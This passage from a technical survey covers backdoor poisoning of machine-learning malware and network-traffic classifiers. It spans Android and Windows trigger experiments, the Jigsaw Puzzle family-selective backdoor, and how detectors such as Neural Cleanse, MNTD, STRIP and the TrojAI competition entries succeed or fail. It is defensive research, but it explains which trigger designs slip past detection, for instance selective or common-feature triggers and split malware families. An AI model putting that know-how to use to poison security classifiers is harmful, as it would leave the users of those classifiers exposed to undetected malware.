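Eight defences were tested against 16-feature triggers made only of features that someone can change in real files. Without a defence, the networks detected less than 0.1% of the malware carrying the triggers.

| Defence | What it does | Windows, 30 poisoned files | Android, 100 poisoned apps |
|---|---|---|---|
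| Isolation Forest | Removes unusual training files | Removed none of the 30 | Removed none of the 100 |
| Activation clustering | Groups training files by their effect inside the network | Removed 2, along with 39,343 ordinary files | Removed none |
| Autoencoder | Replaces each input with a simplified reconstruction | 2% of triggered malware detected | 45% detected |
| DP-SGD | Limits and blurs each file's influence on training | 96–100% detected, but accuracy fell from 99% to 86% | 94–97% detected, but accuracy fell from 98% to 91–92% |
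| Neuron pruning | Removes neurons that react strongly to disturbances | Under 0.1% detected | 1% detected |
| Adversarial training | Trains on inputs altered to cause errors | Under 0.1% detected | Under 0.1% detected |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs the trigger | Found none of the 16 features | Found none of the 16 features |
| MNTD | Learns to recognize backdoored models from examples | AUC 0.84 | AUC 0.53 |

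MNTD did better on Windows, where its example models drew their triggers from 35 changeable features, than on Android, where there were more than 900. (It had done well on Android triggers made of the most benign-leaning features, as in the explanation-guided attack.)

The Neural Cleanse result adds to the discouraging Android test by Yang, Chen and colleagues. The search returned a 37-feature trigger on Windows and a four-feature trigger on Android, and each flipped at least 99% of the samples. The Android trigger was a quarter of the planted trigger's size and shared no features with it. This corresponds to the first row of the table above, where stronger ordinary features displace the planted ones. The search may also have switched off features that the malware needs. Without trigger sizes from clean networks, one cannot tell whether 37 or four features would have looked suspicious.

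### Rare values in a single explanation

After poisoning, the Android trigger's features still ranked outside the 100 most benign-leaning features. Such a ranking can be misleading if it averages over a dataset, because a feature that occurs in few files has a small average even if it strongly affects how those files are classified.

The explanation of a single triggered file could look quite different, at least on Windows. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times the distance between its value and the baseline. If the weight is −0.01 per standard deviation and the baseline is the average, the feature contributes an unnoticeable −0.01 in an ordinary file one standard deviation above the average, but −3 in a triggered file 300 standard deviations above it, where it probably ranks first. The values themselves would also look odd to an analyst, since the Windows trigger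 in these tests included more than 7,000 web addresses and a build date in 2049. Tian and colleagues did not test whether explanations of single files reveal their triggers.

Their own remedy is to remove the empty regions before training. For Windows features, they moved extreme values to the edge of the normal range, divided finely graded features into 100 segments, and merged segments with a density below 8% into their neighbours. Accuracy stayed above 99%, and an attacker who knew about this defence needed 2,000 poisoned files to get 59% of malware past the neural network. On Android, they dropped every feature present in less than 1% of the training apps, but this helped less, and 300 poisoned apps still let 96% of malware through.

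Compression also made trigger inversion partly effective. Neural Cleanse then found six of the 16 planted features on Windows, along with three wrong ones, and five on Android, along with two wrong ones. But once only fairly common values remain, an attacker has to use them, and the trigger will look more like those that blend in with harmless programs.

### Adding up attributions over many files

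A weak but consistent effect should show up in an average over many files. Suppose that each of the 30 trigger features contributes −0.2 on average in triggered files and zero in others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 from file to file. In one file, the difference is less than half a standard deviation. Over 100 triggered files, the standard error of the average is 0.5 / √100 = 0.05, so the difference is four standard errors. Among 2,381 features, chance alone would rarely produce even one deviation that large.

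The calculation assumes that the defender already has 100 triggered files. If only 1% of the files he averages carry the trigger, the difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.002, and he would need a million files to reach four standard errors. He therefore has to group the files first. Høyheim and colleagues grouped network flows by clustering their attributions, but their trigger had only one or two features. Severi, Meyer and colleagues summed SHAP values over a dataset to choose features for an attack, but nobody seems to have tested whether such sums can detect weak, spread-out triggers.

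Averaging removes random variation but not systematic error. SHAP fills in values for the features it treats as unknown, and its conditional version uses values that usually occur with the known ones. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that this can give a nonzero attribution to a feature the classifier ignores, and that the sign of that attribution depends on the dataset.

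For example, suppose a classifier looks only at whether a file is packed (compressed to hide its contents), scoring packed files +2 and others −2. Half of all files are packed, so the average score is zero. A second feature, *R*, plays no part in the score. With two features, its conditional SHAP value is

φ(*R*) = ½ × (average score of files with *R* − average score of all files).

If 80% of the files with *R* are packed, their average score is 1.2 and *R* gets an attribution of +0.6. In a dataset where only 20% of them are packed, *R* gets −0.6, although the classifier is the same. Side effects of inserting a trigger could also get attributions because they occur with the trigger in the training data, and using more files would only make the error look more certain. To find out whether the classifier uses a feature, the defender has to change that feature and observe the score.

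### Scoring features in groups

Thirty contributions of −0.2 add up to −6, so testing them all together would easily detect their effect. The defender doesn't know which features to group, but could use the size of their attributions as a guide. In the Android example, he might copy only the features that contribute less than 0.3 each in magnitude. For the suspect app, these include the whole trigger, and copying them lowers a malware score from +5 to −1. Copying 40 weak features at −0.05 each from a harmless app lowers it only to +3. This works if the weak features of harmless apps add up to little, which the defender would have to check on many such apps.

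Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues look for suspicious combinations in the training data instead. Their method keeps only the most important features (four of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for Windows programs) and clusters the benign-labelled samples by their values for these features. Poisoned samples share the trigger's values, so they should fall into a few small clusters.

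To identify those clusters, the method trains a model on all the malware and the largest benign cluster, which it assumes to be clean. It measures the model's loss on every other cluster, adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training data, and repeats until it has accepted 80% of the clusters. It discards the rest. Ordinary clusters resemble one another, so the model's loss on them gradually falls. A poisoned cluster contains a combination of features that the model can't learn from other clusters, so its loss stays high. In one experiment with about 700 clusters, training on any of the other clusters shown hardly reduced the loss on the poisoned one.

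On botnet traffic, this reduced the attack success rate against decision trees from between 51% and 88% to at most 6%, for poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. On Windows programs, it reduced the success rate of independent triggers from between 25% and 99% to between 6% and 21%. Another version also looked for clusters whose loss changed abnormally after the model trained on them. This reduced the success rate of independent triggers to about 7% or less, and that of combined triggers from between 4% and 49% to below 2%. However, this version raised false alarms on about 2% of benign test programs, which is a lot for a security product.

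More poisoned samples went undetected when the trigger resembled normal data, both for combined triggers on Windows and for ordinary-looking ones in traffic. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues also point out that an attacker could keep poisoned samples from clustering in the reduced space by mixing important and unimportant features, though this would probably weaken the backdoor. Tian's Android trigger is an even harder case, because none of its features was among the 100 most benign-leaning. A filter that keeps 16 features might discard the entire trigger before clustering.

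### Common values in rare combinations

A trigger can consist of common values that seldom occur together. If four values each occur in 20% of 300,000 benign files and are independent, about 0.2⁴ × 300,000 = 480 files should have all four. If none of the benign files does, a suspicious file with all four deserves a closer look, even though each value is ordinary.

A company that retrains regularly can also compare its old and new data. A combination that was absent last year and now occurs in 3,000 benign files might come from poisoning. Counting combinations is feasible for a small set of features. The 17 features that attackers can set in Windows programs form 2,380 groups of four, whereas those in the full EMBER vector form more than a trillion.

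But program features are far from independent. One compiler version fixes several header fields at once, so many combinations that would be common if the features were independent never occur, and a new release can produce thousands of files with a previously unseen combination. Severi, Meyer and colleagues consider this a basic difficulty, because benign software forms dense groups that resemble the ones poisoning creates. A check for rare combinations would find their independent triggers, which no ordinary file matches after three or four features, but it would miss their combined triggers.

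## Triggers that work for one malware family only

Malware authors have little reason to protect each other's programs. If an attacker makes a trigger work only in his own malware, a defender who tries it on other malware will see little effect, even if the trigger's features are strong and unusual. The copy-and-flip test and Neural Cleanse both rely on trying triggers this way.

### Jigsaw Puzzle

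Yang and colleagues built a backdoor for Android malware classifiers, called Jigsaw Puzzle, that is meant to protect only one malware family. Its two pieces are the trigger and whatever the apps of that family have in common. An app with both should be classified as benign. Other malware carrying the trigger should still be classified as malicious, and harmless apps carrying it should still be classified as benign.

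As in other clean-label attacks, the attacker can only add harmless apps to the training data. In the main experiments, he also has the whole training set and knows what type of classifier the defender uses, which is a generous assumption.

The researchers collected 149,534 apps from 2015 and 2016, including 14,775 malware apps from 400 families. They used two thirds of the apps to train a small neural network on 10,000 Drebin features. They poisoned only 100 benign apps, or 0.1% of the training set. The table shows how often the trigger got malware past the classifier, first when the researchers edited only feature vectors and then when they built the trigger into real apps.

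| Protected family | Apps | Vectors: protected family | Vectors: other malware | Real apps: protected family | Real apps: other malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 98% | 18% | 88% | 4% |
| Mobisec | 48 | 98% | 23% | 93% | 13% |
| Adwo | 60 | 81% | 28% | 97% | 91% |
| Youmi | 65 | 80% | 48% | 93% | 88% |
| Cussul | 117 | 92% | 66% | 89% | 63% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95% | 50% | 92% | 42% |
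| Anydown | 188 | 96% | 14% | 69% | 29% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 93% | 9% | 79% | 4% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74% | 12% | 100% | 99% |
| Kuguo | 2,845 | 97% | 41% | 100% | 92% |

When added to feature vectors, the triggers succeeded on average 90% of the time in the protected family and 31% in other malware. They hardly affected the classifier's performance on ordinary apps. In the 2023 published version of the paper by Yang and colleagues, four of the triggers lost their selectivity in real apps because of side-effect features. The 2022 preprint had tested only the triggers for Mobisec, Leadbolt and Tencentprotect in real apps, and all three stayed selective.

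Some of the successes may be plain evasion, where the trigger would fool a clean classifier too. The researchers counted only malware that a clean classifier detects without the trigger, but they don't report how often it would miss that malware with the trigger. When they planted the Leadbolt trigger in a support vector machine instead, it succeeded 20% of the time with 0.1% of the training data poisoned and 76% of the time with 0.5%. Poisoning clearly matters, then, since evasion would not depend on the amount of poison. The success rate on other malware also rose, from 6% to 46%, so an attacker who doesn't know the classifier may have to accept a trigger that also works for much other malware.

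### Two pieces and one explanation

A classifier that adds up one weight per feature cannot learn to respond to such a combination. If the weights of a trigger's features total −5, adding the trigger lowers the score of any app that lacks those features by 5, whoever wrote it. The trigger can still look selective if the attacker's malware scores +4 and most other malware scores +8, because the first drops to −1 and the rest only to +3. This may explain part of the result with the support vector machine, because Yang and colleagues found that Leadbolt apps lay further from its decision boundary than Mobisec apps, which were easier to protect.

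A neural network can learn to respond to the combination of a trigger and a pattern shared by one malware family. Suppose the family's pattern adds 1 to the malware score, the trigger alone subtracts 0.5, and the two together subtract another 5. An app from the family with other evidence worth +3 scores +4 without the trigger and 3 + 1 − 0.5 − 5 = −1.5 with it, so the trigger changes the verdict to benign. If an analyst copies the trigger into unrelated malware that scores +4, the score falls only to +3.5, so the verdict doesn't change and the copy-and-flip test misses the trigger.

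SHAP still identifies the trigger in the protected app. It divides the joint effect of −5 equally between the two pieces, so the trigger gets −0.5 − 2.5 = −3 and the family's pattern gets 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. If the analyst copies both pieces into the unrelated malware, its score becomes 4 + 1 − 0.5 − 5 = −0.5, and the verdict flips. The test can therefore work if the analyst also copies the family's pattern, but that pattern may be spread over dozens of features with small attributions, too many to copy in a meaningful test.

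It would be easier to copy the top features into malware that already has the pattern, so an analyst could run the test on the known malware most similar to the suspect file. Yang and colleagues did not try any saliency method on their backdoor.

### Neural Cleanse on an Android classifier

Yang and colleagues consulted the inventors of Neural Cleanse about adapting it to Android apps. They restricted the search to adding features, as their attack does, and rounded mask values above 0.5 to 1. They then ran the adapted method on clean and poisoned classifiers. The table, which is the same in the preprint's appendix and the published paper's supplement, gives the number of features in each reconstructed trigger.

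| Protected family | Planted trigger | Towards "benign": clean | Towards "benign": poisoned | Towards "malicious": clean | Towards "malicious": poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 20 | 21 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Leadbolt | 18 | 21 | 20 | 6 | 7 |
| Tencentprotect | 23 | 21 | 22 | 7 | 8 |

All the reconstructed triggers worked more than 99% of the time. Those that change the classification to "benign", the attacker's target, are about the same size for clean and poisoned classifiers. The largest difference is for Mobisec, where the poisoned classifier's trigger is larger, although a backdoor should make the smallest trigger smaller.

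One cause of the failure is that two classes are too few for the usual outlier test, so the researchers could only compare trigger sizes directly. Comparing the two classes with each other would have been misleading, because the smaller trigger always leads to "malicious", in clean classifiers as well as poisoned ones. A few suspicious features are probably enough to get an app classified as malicious, whereas added harmless features have to outweigh all the suspicious ones already there.

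The other cause is that the planted trigger does not flip most malware. Leadbolt apps make up 1.4% of the malware in the dataset, so in a random mixture the Leadbolt trigger would succeed about

0.014 × 93% + 0.986 × 9% ≈ 10%

of the time. The same calculation gives about 24% for Mobisec and 50% for Tencentprotect. Neural Cleanse requires 99%, so it has to reject all three triggers, even if it comes across them, and DeBackdoor's threshold of 95% would exclude them too.

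Neural Cleanse could not give a verdict because there was no third class, but that doesn't explain why the trigger sizes were so similar. Yang and colleagues suspect that clean classifiers also have natural triggers, which are combinations of features that let malware through. Since 21 features were enough to get nearly all malware past a clean classifier, a planted trigger of about 20 would not look unusually small even if it were universal. They don't report running Neural Cleanse on a universal backdoor, so we can't tell from the table how much the trigger's selectivity contributed to the failure. The search also failed to recover Tian and colleagues' universal Android trigger, which suggests that the failure did not require a selective trigger.

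### Detectors that do not reconstruct a trigger

Yang and colleagues also tested MNTD and STRIP, which look for signs of a backdoor without trying to recover the trigger.

MNTD trains a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their outputs for the same set of artificial inputs, called queries. The classifier learns from example models, and the backdoored ones use random triggers. An optional step, query tuning, adjusts the queries during training to make the two groups easier to separate. For the Android tests, the researchers trained 2,304 clean and 2,304 backdoored example models and used 100 queries, each starting as an imaginary app with 10 to 100 random features. They tested MNTD on 256 clean and 256 backdoored classifiers.

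For STRIP, they mixed each suspicious app with clean ones by adding its feature vector to those of 100 random apps. A trigger should keep the predictions for these mixtures confident, which STRIP measures by their entropy. If *p* is the probability of "benign", the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

The prediction's entropy is 1 bit when the classifier is undecided and 0.29 bits when it is 95% sure, so a low average over the mixtures suggests a trigger.

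The table compares the AUCs, using the query-tuned version of MNTD. The universal backdoor uses 10 to 20 of the features that most strongly indicate benign software, and it works on almost all malware.

| Backdoor | Classifier | MNTD | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-guided | Windows, decision trees | 0.919 | not tested |
| Explanation-guided | Android, neural network | 0.862 | not tested |
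| Universal | Android, neural network | 0.960 | 0.801 |
| Selective, Mobisec | Android, neural network | 0.518 | 0.486 |
| Selective, Leadbolt | Android, neural network | 0.545 | 0.396 |
| Selective, Tencentprotect | Android, neural network | 0.533 | 0.472 |

### Why MNTD missed the selective backdoor

A universal trigger changes the output for almost any query that contains it. A selective trigger should do so only if the query also resembles the protected family, and a query built from random app features rarely will. But the tests also differ in other ways that could have made the selective backdoor harder to detect.

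For one universal backdoor, MNTD's example models drew their triggers from the most benign-leaning features, and for the other, from the features that the attacker could modify. For the selective backdoor, they first had to draw from all 10,000 features, so MNTD had less information about the likely trigger. The researchers therefore repeated the test on triggers built into real apps and gave MNTD the exact list of 2,171 features that the attacker could add, which no real defender would have. The AUCs were still only 0.476 to 0.515, compared with 0.514 to 0.524 without the list, so a lack of information about the attacker's features does not explain the failure.

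The attacks also differed in how much training data they poisoned. With 0.1% poisoned, the explanation-guided backdoor on Android let only 34% of malware through, so Yang and colleagues tested MNTD on a stronger version with 4% poisoned and an 80-feature trigger. The selective backdoors needed only 0.1% to 0.2%. Light poisoning may leave fewer signs in a model whether or not the trigger is selective. However, MNTD also did poorly on selective backdoors in support vector machines with 0.5% to 1% poisoned, where its AUCs were 0.457, 0.551 and 0.660.

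Another test suggests that selectivity is not the only reason MNTD misses these backdoors. The attacker had limited data and the wrong type of model, and built the triggers into real apps. The triggers for Mobisec and Tencentprotect then worked on 81% and 85% of other malware, so they were nearly universal. MNTD was run without query tuning this time, and its AUCs were 0.117 and 0.002. That is worse than guessing, since MNTD consistently scored the poisoned classifiers as cleaner than the clean ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to differences between MNTD's example models and the classifiers it was tested on. A defender wouldn't know in advance to reverse MNTD's verdicts.

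A defender could also put selective backdoors in the example models. Yang and colleagues mention random triggers in their experiments but do not make clear whether those triggers worked on all malware or on one family. They do note that MNTD was very slow to train and had to be trained separately for each family.

### What the STRIP result measures

STRIP was not very effective even against the universal backdoor. When its threshold wrongly flagged 15% of clean apps, it missed 34% of triggered ones, and when it wrongly flagged only 3% of clean apps, it missed 97%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the sum of two sparse vectors is often unlike any real app, which makes the classifier less certain even when a trigger is present. Clean apps may also be hard to distinguish from triggered ones, because about 90% of the apps in the dataset are benign, so a benign app mixed with random others will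 often be classified as benign every time, as a triggered app should be.

Against the selective backdoors, STRIP missed 88% to 90% of triggered apps at the 15% setting, slightly more than the 85% that random guessing would miss. But the test included 2,000 triggered apps, both malware and benign, and the three protected families have only 48, 210 and 142 apps in the whole dataset, so at most about a tenth of the triggered apps could have come from the protected family. The trigger was not meant to affect most of the others, so missing them would not harm the defender. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well STRIP detects the malware that the attacker wants to protect.

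### The training data

A company that holds the training data can search it for the poisoned benign apps, which all contain the trigger whether or not it is selective. Yang and colleagues tried activation clustering, which divides each class into two groups and treats a group with less than 35% of the class's samples as a sign of poisoning. It flagged the malware class in every model, although nobody had poisoned any malware, because that class always split into groups of 4% and 96%. It also flagged the benign class in two of the three clean models and two of the three poisoned ones.

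The researchers suggest that apps within one class are too varied for the method. The 100 poisoned apps also made up only about 0.1% of the benign class, far too few to explain how the class split.

### Searching one family at a time

A defender could run trigger inversion separately on each malware family. The Leadbolt trigger works 93% of the time on Leadbolt apps, so a search could accept it if the threshold were slightly lower than 99%. The defender could also require a candidate to leave other malware unaffected, which would exclude the natural triggers that flip the classifier's verdict on all malware. Yang and colleagues mention the family-by-family search as a possible defence but do not test it.

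The number of searches is manageable. Searching for triggers in 400 families, with one suspect classifier and nine clean ones for comparison, takes 4,000 searches, or about four weeks on one machine at ten minutes each. Yang and colleagues needed up to two hours to compute the attacker's trigger for one family, but that included repeatedly retraining a classifier. The defender could start with the 13 largest families, which account for about 80% of the malware in this dataset. That would leave out Mobisec and Leadbolt, and it could miss the attacker's family, which may well be small.

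False alarms are a bigger problem. If each search has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a backdoor and the searches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 400 families is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the defender can allow each family only about one false alarm in 8,000 searches. Nine clean classifiers are far too few to set such a strict threshold.

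The trigger sizes also become harder to interpret. Outside the 13 largest families, the average family in this dataset has about eight apps. It is easier to get a few similar apps misclassified with one small change than thousands of different ones, so even a clean classifier will often have very small triggers for such a family. Each family therefore needs its own comparison with clean classifiers. Requiring that a candidate trigger not work on other malware may not help much, because clean classifiers can also have shortcuts that apply to only one family. Nobody seems to have measured how common these shortcuts are.

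Yang and colleagues object that an attacker could split the malware into subfamilies and give each its own backdoor. The attacker could also abandon old versions that antivirus products already detect and protect only new ones, made as different from the old as possible. The defender would then search the wrong groups.

Their own results somewhat weaken this objection. They tested triggers computed from 2015 and 2016 apps on 2017 to 2020 versions of eight families. The triggers worked on 48% of the newer apps in one family and on 66% to 89% in the other seven. Old samples can therefore help find a trigger that protects newer malware, at least if the malware's author has not deliberately changed the family's pattern. A defender may well have such samples. The backdoor still worked at least 88% of the time when the researchers included about two thirds of a family's apps in the training data,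 correctly labelled as malware.

An attacker who splits a family also has to poison more of the training data. If each of ten subfamilies needs 100 poisoned apps, the poisoned share rises from 0.1% to 1%. Yang and colleagues did not test whether ten such backdoors can coexist in one classifier. A defender could respond by grouping malware by similarity instead of by family name, but would have to guess how finely to divide it, and smaller groups produce more false alarms.

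### Making a selective trigger harder to build

Yang and colleagues also suggest removing features that distinguish one malware family from another while keeping those that distinguish malware from benign apps. A trigger would then have less of a family pattern to depend on. For example, the features common in the Cussul and Tencentprotect families are also common in other malware, and the triggers for these families worked on 66% and 50% of other malware, respectively. However, both backdoors still evaded MNTD, so families would have to be even more alike for this approach to help that detector. Removing the features might also make the classifier less accurate.

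Selective triggers seem harder to build for Windows programs. Yang and colleagues tested triggers for ten malware families from a dataset of 134,435 Windows files. The triggers worked on 77% to 100% of the malware they were meant to protect, but also on 31% to 97% of other malware. After they adjusted the attack for the four least selective families, the highest rate on other malware was 73%. They suggest that features with many possible values make it harder to find a change that affects only one family. They edited only feature vectors, not the programs themselves, so it may not be possible to put these triggers into working programs.

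In a 2023 talk, Yang and colleagues also suggested a simpler precaution, collecting benign training samples only from reliable sources. This would keep out the poisoned apps regardless of which malware family they protect, but it doesn't help a customer who has only the finished classifier.

A later defense doesn't require guessing the family. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) briefly retrain a suspect network on clean data while counteracting the neurons that seem to carry a backdoor. They report that this reduced attack success rates from 100% to almost zero with only 1% of the training data, and that it also worked against Jigsaw Puzzle. The method doesn't reconstruct the trigger, so even if the repair succeeds, the owner doesn't learn which malware the backdoor was protecting.

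## Detection results on poisoned malware and traffic models in the TrojAI program

Each trigger-inversion test described so far used a few poisoned security classifiers. Between 2022 and 2024, the TrojAI program produced more than 2,000 models for security tasks and had research teams compete to tell the poisoned ones from the clean ones. The best detectors were almost perfect on PDF and Android malware classifiers but much weaker on traffic classifiers. The competition scored detectors on recognizing poisoned models, not on finding the triggers, and some of the best detectors never looked for a trigger.

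### Five sets of models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the competition in rounds, each with its own kind of model. Across the program, about half the models were poisoned. Reese and colleagues describe five rounds on security tasks. The sizes in the table are averages computed from each dataset's total size.

| Round | Input | Network | Labelled example models | Withheld models | Size per model |
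|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 135 features | 2 to 7 layers | 120 | 240 | 0.2 MB |
| Android malware, November 2023 | Drebin features | Small feed-forward | 120 | 240 | 8 MB |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 784 bytes | ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 | 48 | 96 | 61 MB |
| Botnet traffic, March 2024 | 784 bytes, random addresses | ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 | 384 | 96 | 61 MB |
| Packers, August 2024 | Raw bytes | MalConv | 120 | 924 | 3 MB |

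For the PDF round, the evaluators trained classifiers on 9,000 benign and 10,982 malicious documents, using features such as the number of pages or JavaScript objects. They ranked the features with SHAP, took between 3 and 30 of the most important ones as the trigger, and gave them either the most common or the rarest values in the data. They then inserted the trigger into benign training samples without changing the labels. They used software to check whether each altered vector still corresponded to a valid PDF, and discarded those that didn't. Some triggers were far from compact, since 30 features take up 22% of the vector.

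NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the dataset's public record, describes the Android classifiers as small networks that label feature vectors as malware or clean. Their triggers consist only of permissions and hardware requests.

The traffic classifiers distinguish botnet communication from ordinary traffic such as Gmail or Skype. They treat the first 784 bytes of a session as a 28 × 28 greyscale image. The trigger may change only payload bytes, so the packet headers stay valid. However, the program that receives the packets must also be able to process the altered payload, which valid headers don't guarantee.

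NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) describes the repeat of this round, which used the same architectures and source data. The evaluators randomized the hardware and internet addresses in every packet to keep the classifiers from overfitting to them. Classifiers in the earlier round may therefore have learned to recognize particular machines instead of botnet behaviour.

In the last round, a MalConv network classifies malware files by the packer that produced them. The trigger is an additional section of arbitrary bytes, which makes the network more likely to predict "upx", the name of a common packer. The task has more than two classes, so a defender could at least try Neural Cleanse's outlier test. But NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) states that the dataset is for removing the trigger's effect, not detecting it. The results tables in the final report's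 two detection chapters have no scores for this round or for the repeated traffic round.

### One probability per model

Each team submitted a program, which NIST ran on models that the team had never seen. For each model, the program returned a probability *p* that the model was poisoned. NIST at first ranked the teams by cross-entropy, the average of

−log *p* for poisoned models and −log(1 − *p*) for clean ones.

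A detector that assigns every model a 50% probability of being poisoned has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and lower is better. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, so the teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. NIST later switched to the AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

Neither measure depends on whether the detector finds the correct trigger. Suppose a poisoned Android classifier responds to three permissions. A detector that reconstructs three wrong permissions and reports a 95% probability of poisoning scores as well as one that reconstructs the right three and reports 95%, and better than one that reconstructs the right three but reports 40%. When Tian and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on Android, it recovered none of the 16 planted features, yet it could have scored well in this competition if its reconstructed triggers had been smaller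 for poisoned models than for clean ones.

### The scores

The table lists the AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for the security rounds. SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) are research institutes that took part in the program. The ICSI results are identified only by the number of the round and the label "malware detection", but the order of the rounds implies that they are for the PDF, Android and first traffic datasets.

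| Team | What the detector examined | PDF | Android | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI | Statistics of the weights | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Boston University | Attributions | up to 0.99 | | |
| SRI | Histograms of the weights | 0.67 | | |
| SRI | The weights themselves | 0.80 | | |
| SRI | Gradients of the weights | 0.91 | | |
| SRI | Not described | | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Evaluators | Gradients | | 0.87 | |

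ICSI's detector computes simple statistics for the weights in each part of a network, such as their mean, their largest value and various measures of their overall size. It needs no programs or packets. A second classifier, such as a random forest, learns from labelled example models which statistics indicate poisoning. Evaluating all the models took 9 to 12 minutes per round. The detector outputs a probability but does not identify which input features matter.

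SRI tried three ways of examining the weights on the PDF round. A network that learned directly from the weights did better than one that received only histograms. The best method used gradients that show how changing the model's weights would alter its output on triggered inputs. A defender facing an unknown backdoor has no such inputs and would first need to search for candidates.

The Boston University detector is the closest to saliency-based localization. It computes an attribution for each feature by multiplying the feature's value by a gradient,

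attribution = *x* · ∇ₓ*L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)),

where *L* is the loss for label *y*. It can also use integrated gradients. A classifier trained on clean and poisoned example models then looks for differences in the attributions. Unlike saliency-based localization, it uses the whole pattern of attributions to judge the model, not a single prediction.

On Android, multiplying the gradient by the input could hide a trigger, just as an all-zero baseline could. An ordinary app lacks most of the trigger's permissions, so those features are 0 and get an attribution of 0 however large the gradient is. Plain gradients would still show that adding one of these permissions changes the classifier's output substantially.

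None of these detectors relies on finding an outlier among the classes, so they can still score well on models with only two classes. In the September 2022 image round, however, detectors did worse on models with fewer classes, correctly classifying 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of the others.

### The combined trigger on Android

While designing the Android round, the evaluators tried existing detection methods on their models because they wanted the round to be difficult. The most successful, a classifier that uses gradients, had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on models with a combined trigger, which is made of values that already occur together in harmless programs.

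These two figures reveal more than they seem to. If a detector faces several types of trigger and the same clean models throughout, its overall AUC is the average of its AUCs for the separate types, weighted by the number of poisoned models of each type. For a share *s* of combined triggers and an AUC of *a* on the rest,

0.87 = 0.62*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*.

Since *a* cannot exceed 1, at most about 34% of the poisoned models in the trial could have had combined triggers. If one third did, the AUC on the others was 0.995. The gradient classifier may therefore have been nearly perfect at detecting triggers with conspicuous values but not much better than guessing on triggers that blend in.

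This fits a theoretical analysis by another team in the program, from Indiana University Bloomington, which relates the difficulty of detection to the distance between what a clean model and a backdoored one have learned. That distance depends partly on how much the backdoor changes the output on triggered inputs. With a combined trigger, a clean classifier may already label much of the triggered malware benign, so the backdoor changes the output less.

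SRI's score of 0.99 on the finished round doesn't show whether its detector overcame this difficulty, because the description of the round doesn't say what proportion of the poisoned models had combined triggers. The detector's AUC on those models must have been at least 0.97 if they made up a third of the poisoned models, but it could have been 0.5 if they made up only 2%.

### What SRI's detector did

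SRI's scores for Android and traffic models appear in the results table at the end of the chapter on trigger inversion, but they are not evidence that SRI reconstructed triggers for these models. The chapter describes no inversion method for programs or network traffic. It describes SRI's methods only for images, text, combinations of the two, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to act in an environment.

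The same table includes SRI's results on reinforcement learning, where the method "does not perform explicitly trigger inversion", according to the chapter. A detector's inclusion in the table is therefore not evidence that it reconstructed a trigger.

The method for reinforcement learning works on untriggered inputs. For each one, it computes the Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each input feature would change each output. It passes these tables, along with a measure of how undecided the model is, to a neural network trained on clean and poisoned examples. In one test environment, the model has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Clean models gave the lava negative attributions, which kept them away from it, but a poisoned model did not.

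SRI may have used a similar method on the Android classifiers. Jacobians are easy to compute for small networks, and a permission that strongly favours "benign" would stand out in them. This is a guess based on the other methods, and SRI may have used different detectors for Android and for traffic.

If the guess is right, the detector would help an analyst look for the trigger, because the permissions with unusually large gradients might belong to it. The analyst would still have to add those permissions to known malware and check whether the classifier's verdict changes. The AUC of 0.99 does not measure how often that check would succeed.

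### Why traffic was harder

ICSI's scores fell from 0.99 on Android to 0.72 on traffic, almost exactly as SRI's did. ICSI examined only weights, so if SRI examined something else, the drop probably comes from the models or the design of the round rather than from one detection method. Reese and colleagues do not test any explanation for these two rounds, but several seem plausible.

One difference is that the traffic models were about seven times as large as the Android models. In a separate experiment that held the dataset and trigger type fixed, ICSI found that its detector became less accurate as models grew. Its explanation is that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, whereas a small network needs larger, more visible ones. ICSI also warns that the effect of size is hard to isolate, because a detector for larger models has more statistics to learn from and so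 needs more example models.

Teams had only 48 labelled traffic models, compared with 120 for Android. The accuracy of one of SRI's detectors for image models rose by about 10% with every tenfold increase in the number of example models. The March 2024 round increased the number of labelled traffic models from 48 to 384, so its scores could show how much the shortage had affected detection.

The type of input could also affect detection. An Android trigger switches on a few named features, while a traffic trigger changes some of the 784 bytes, and a byte in the same position can mean different things in different sessions. If clean traffic classifiers had learned to rely on particular addresses, they might have responded sharply to small changes in a few bytes, which would make them look poisoned. The randomized addresses in the later round should have reduced that problem.

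The small number of models also makes the traffic scores imprecise. If each score comes from one withheld set of 48 models, half of them poisoned, an AUC of 0.71 has a standard error of about 0.075, and the true value could plausibly be between 0.56 and 0.86. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 0.71 and 0.99, but the difference between SRI's 0.71 and ICSI's 0.72 is too small to distinguish from chance.

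The traffic results look even weaker when measured by cross-entropy. SRI's was 0.65, barely better than the 0.69 for always answering 50%. ICSI's was worse, at 0.97, because its detector sometimes gave a high probability to the wrong answer. SRI's detector ranked the Android models almost perfectly, but its cross-entropy on them was 0.29, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a typical probability of only about 75%.

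### A defender with one model

These detectors must first learn from classifiers labelled clean or poisoned. A customer who has bought a single malware classifier would therefore have to train dozens of clean and poisoned ones, guessing the vendor's architecture, training data and training procedure, as well as the kind of trigger an attacker would use. MNTD has the same requirement, and its accuracy fell when the guesses were wrong.

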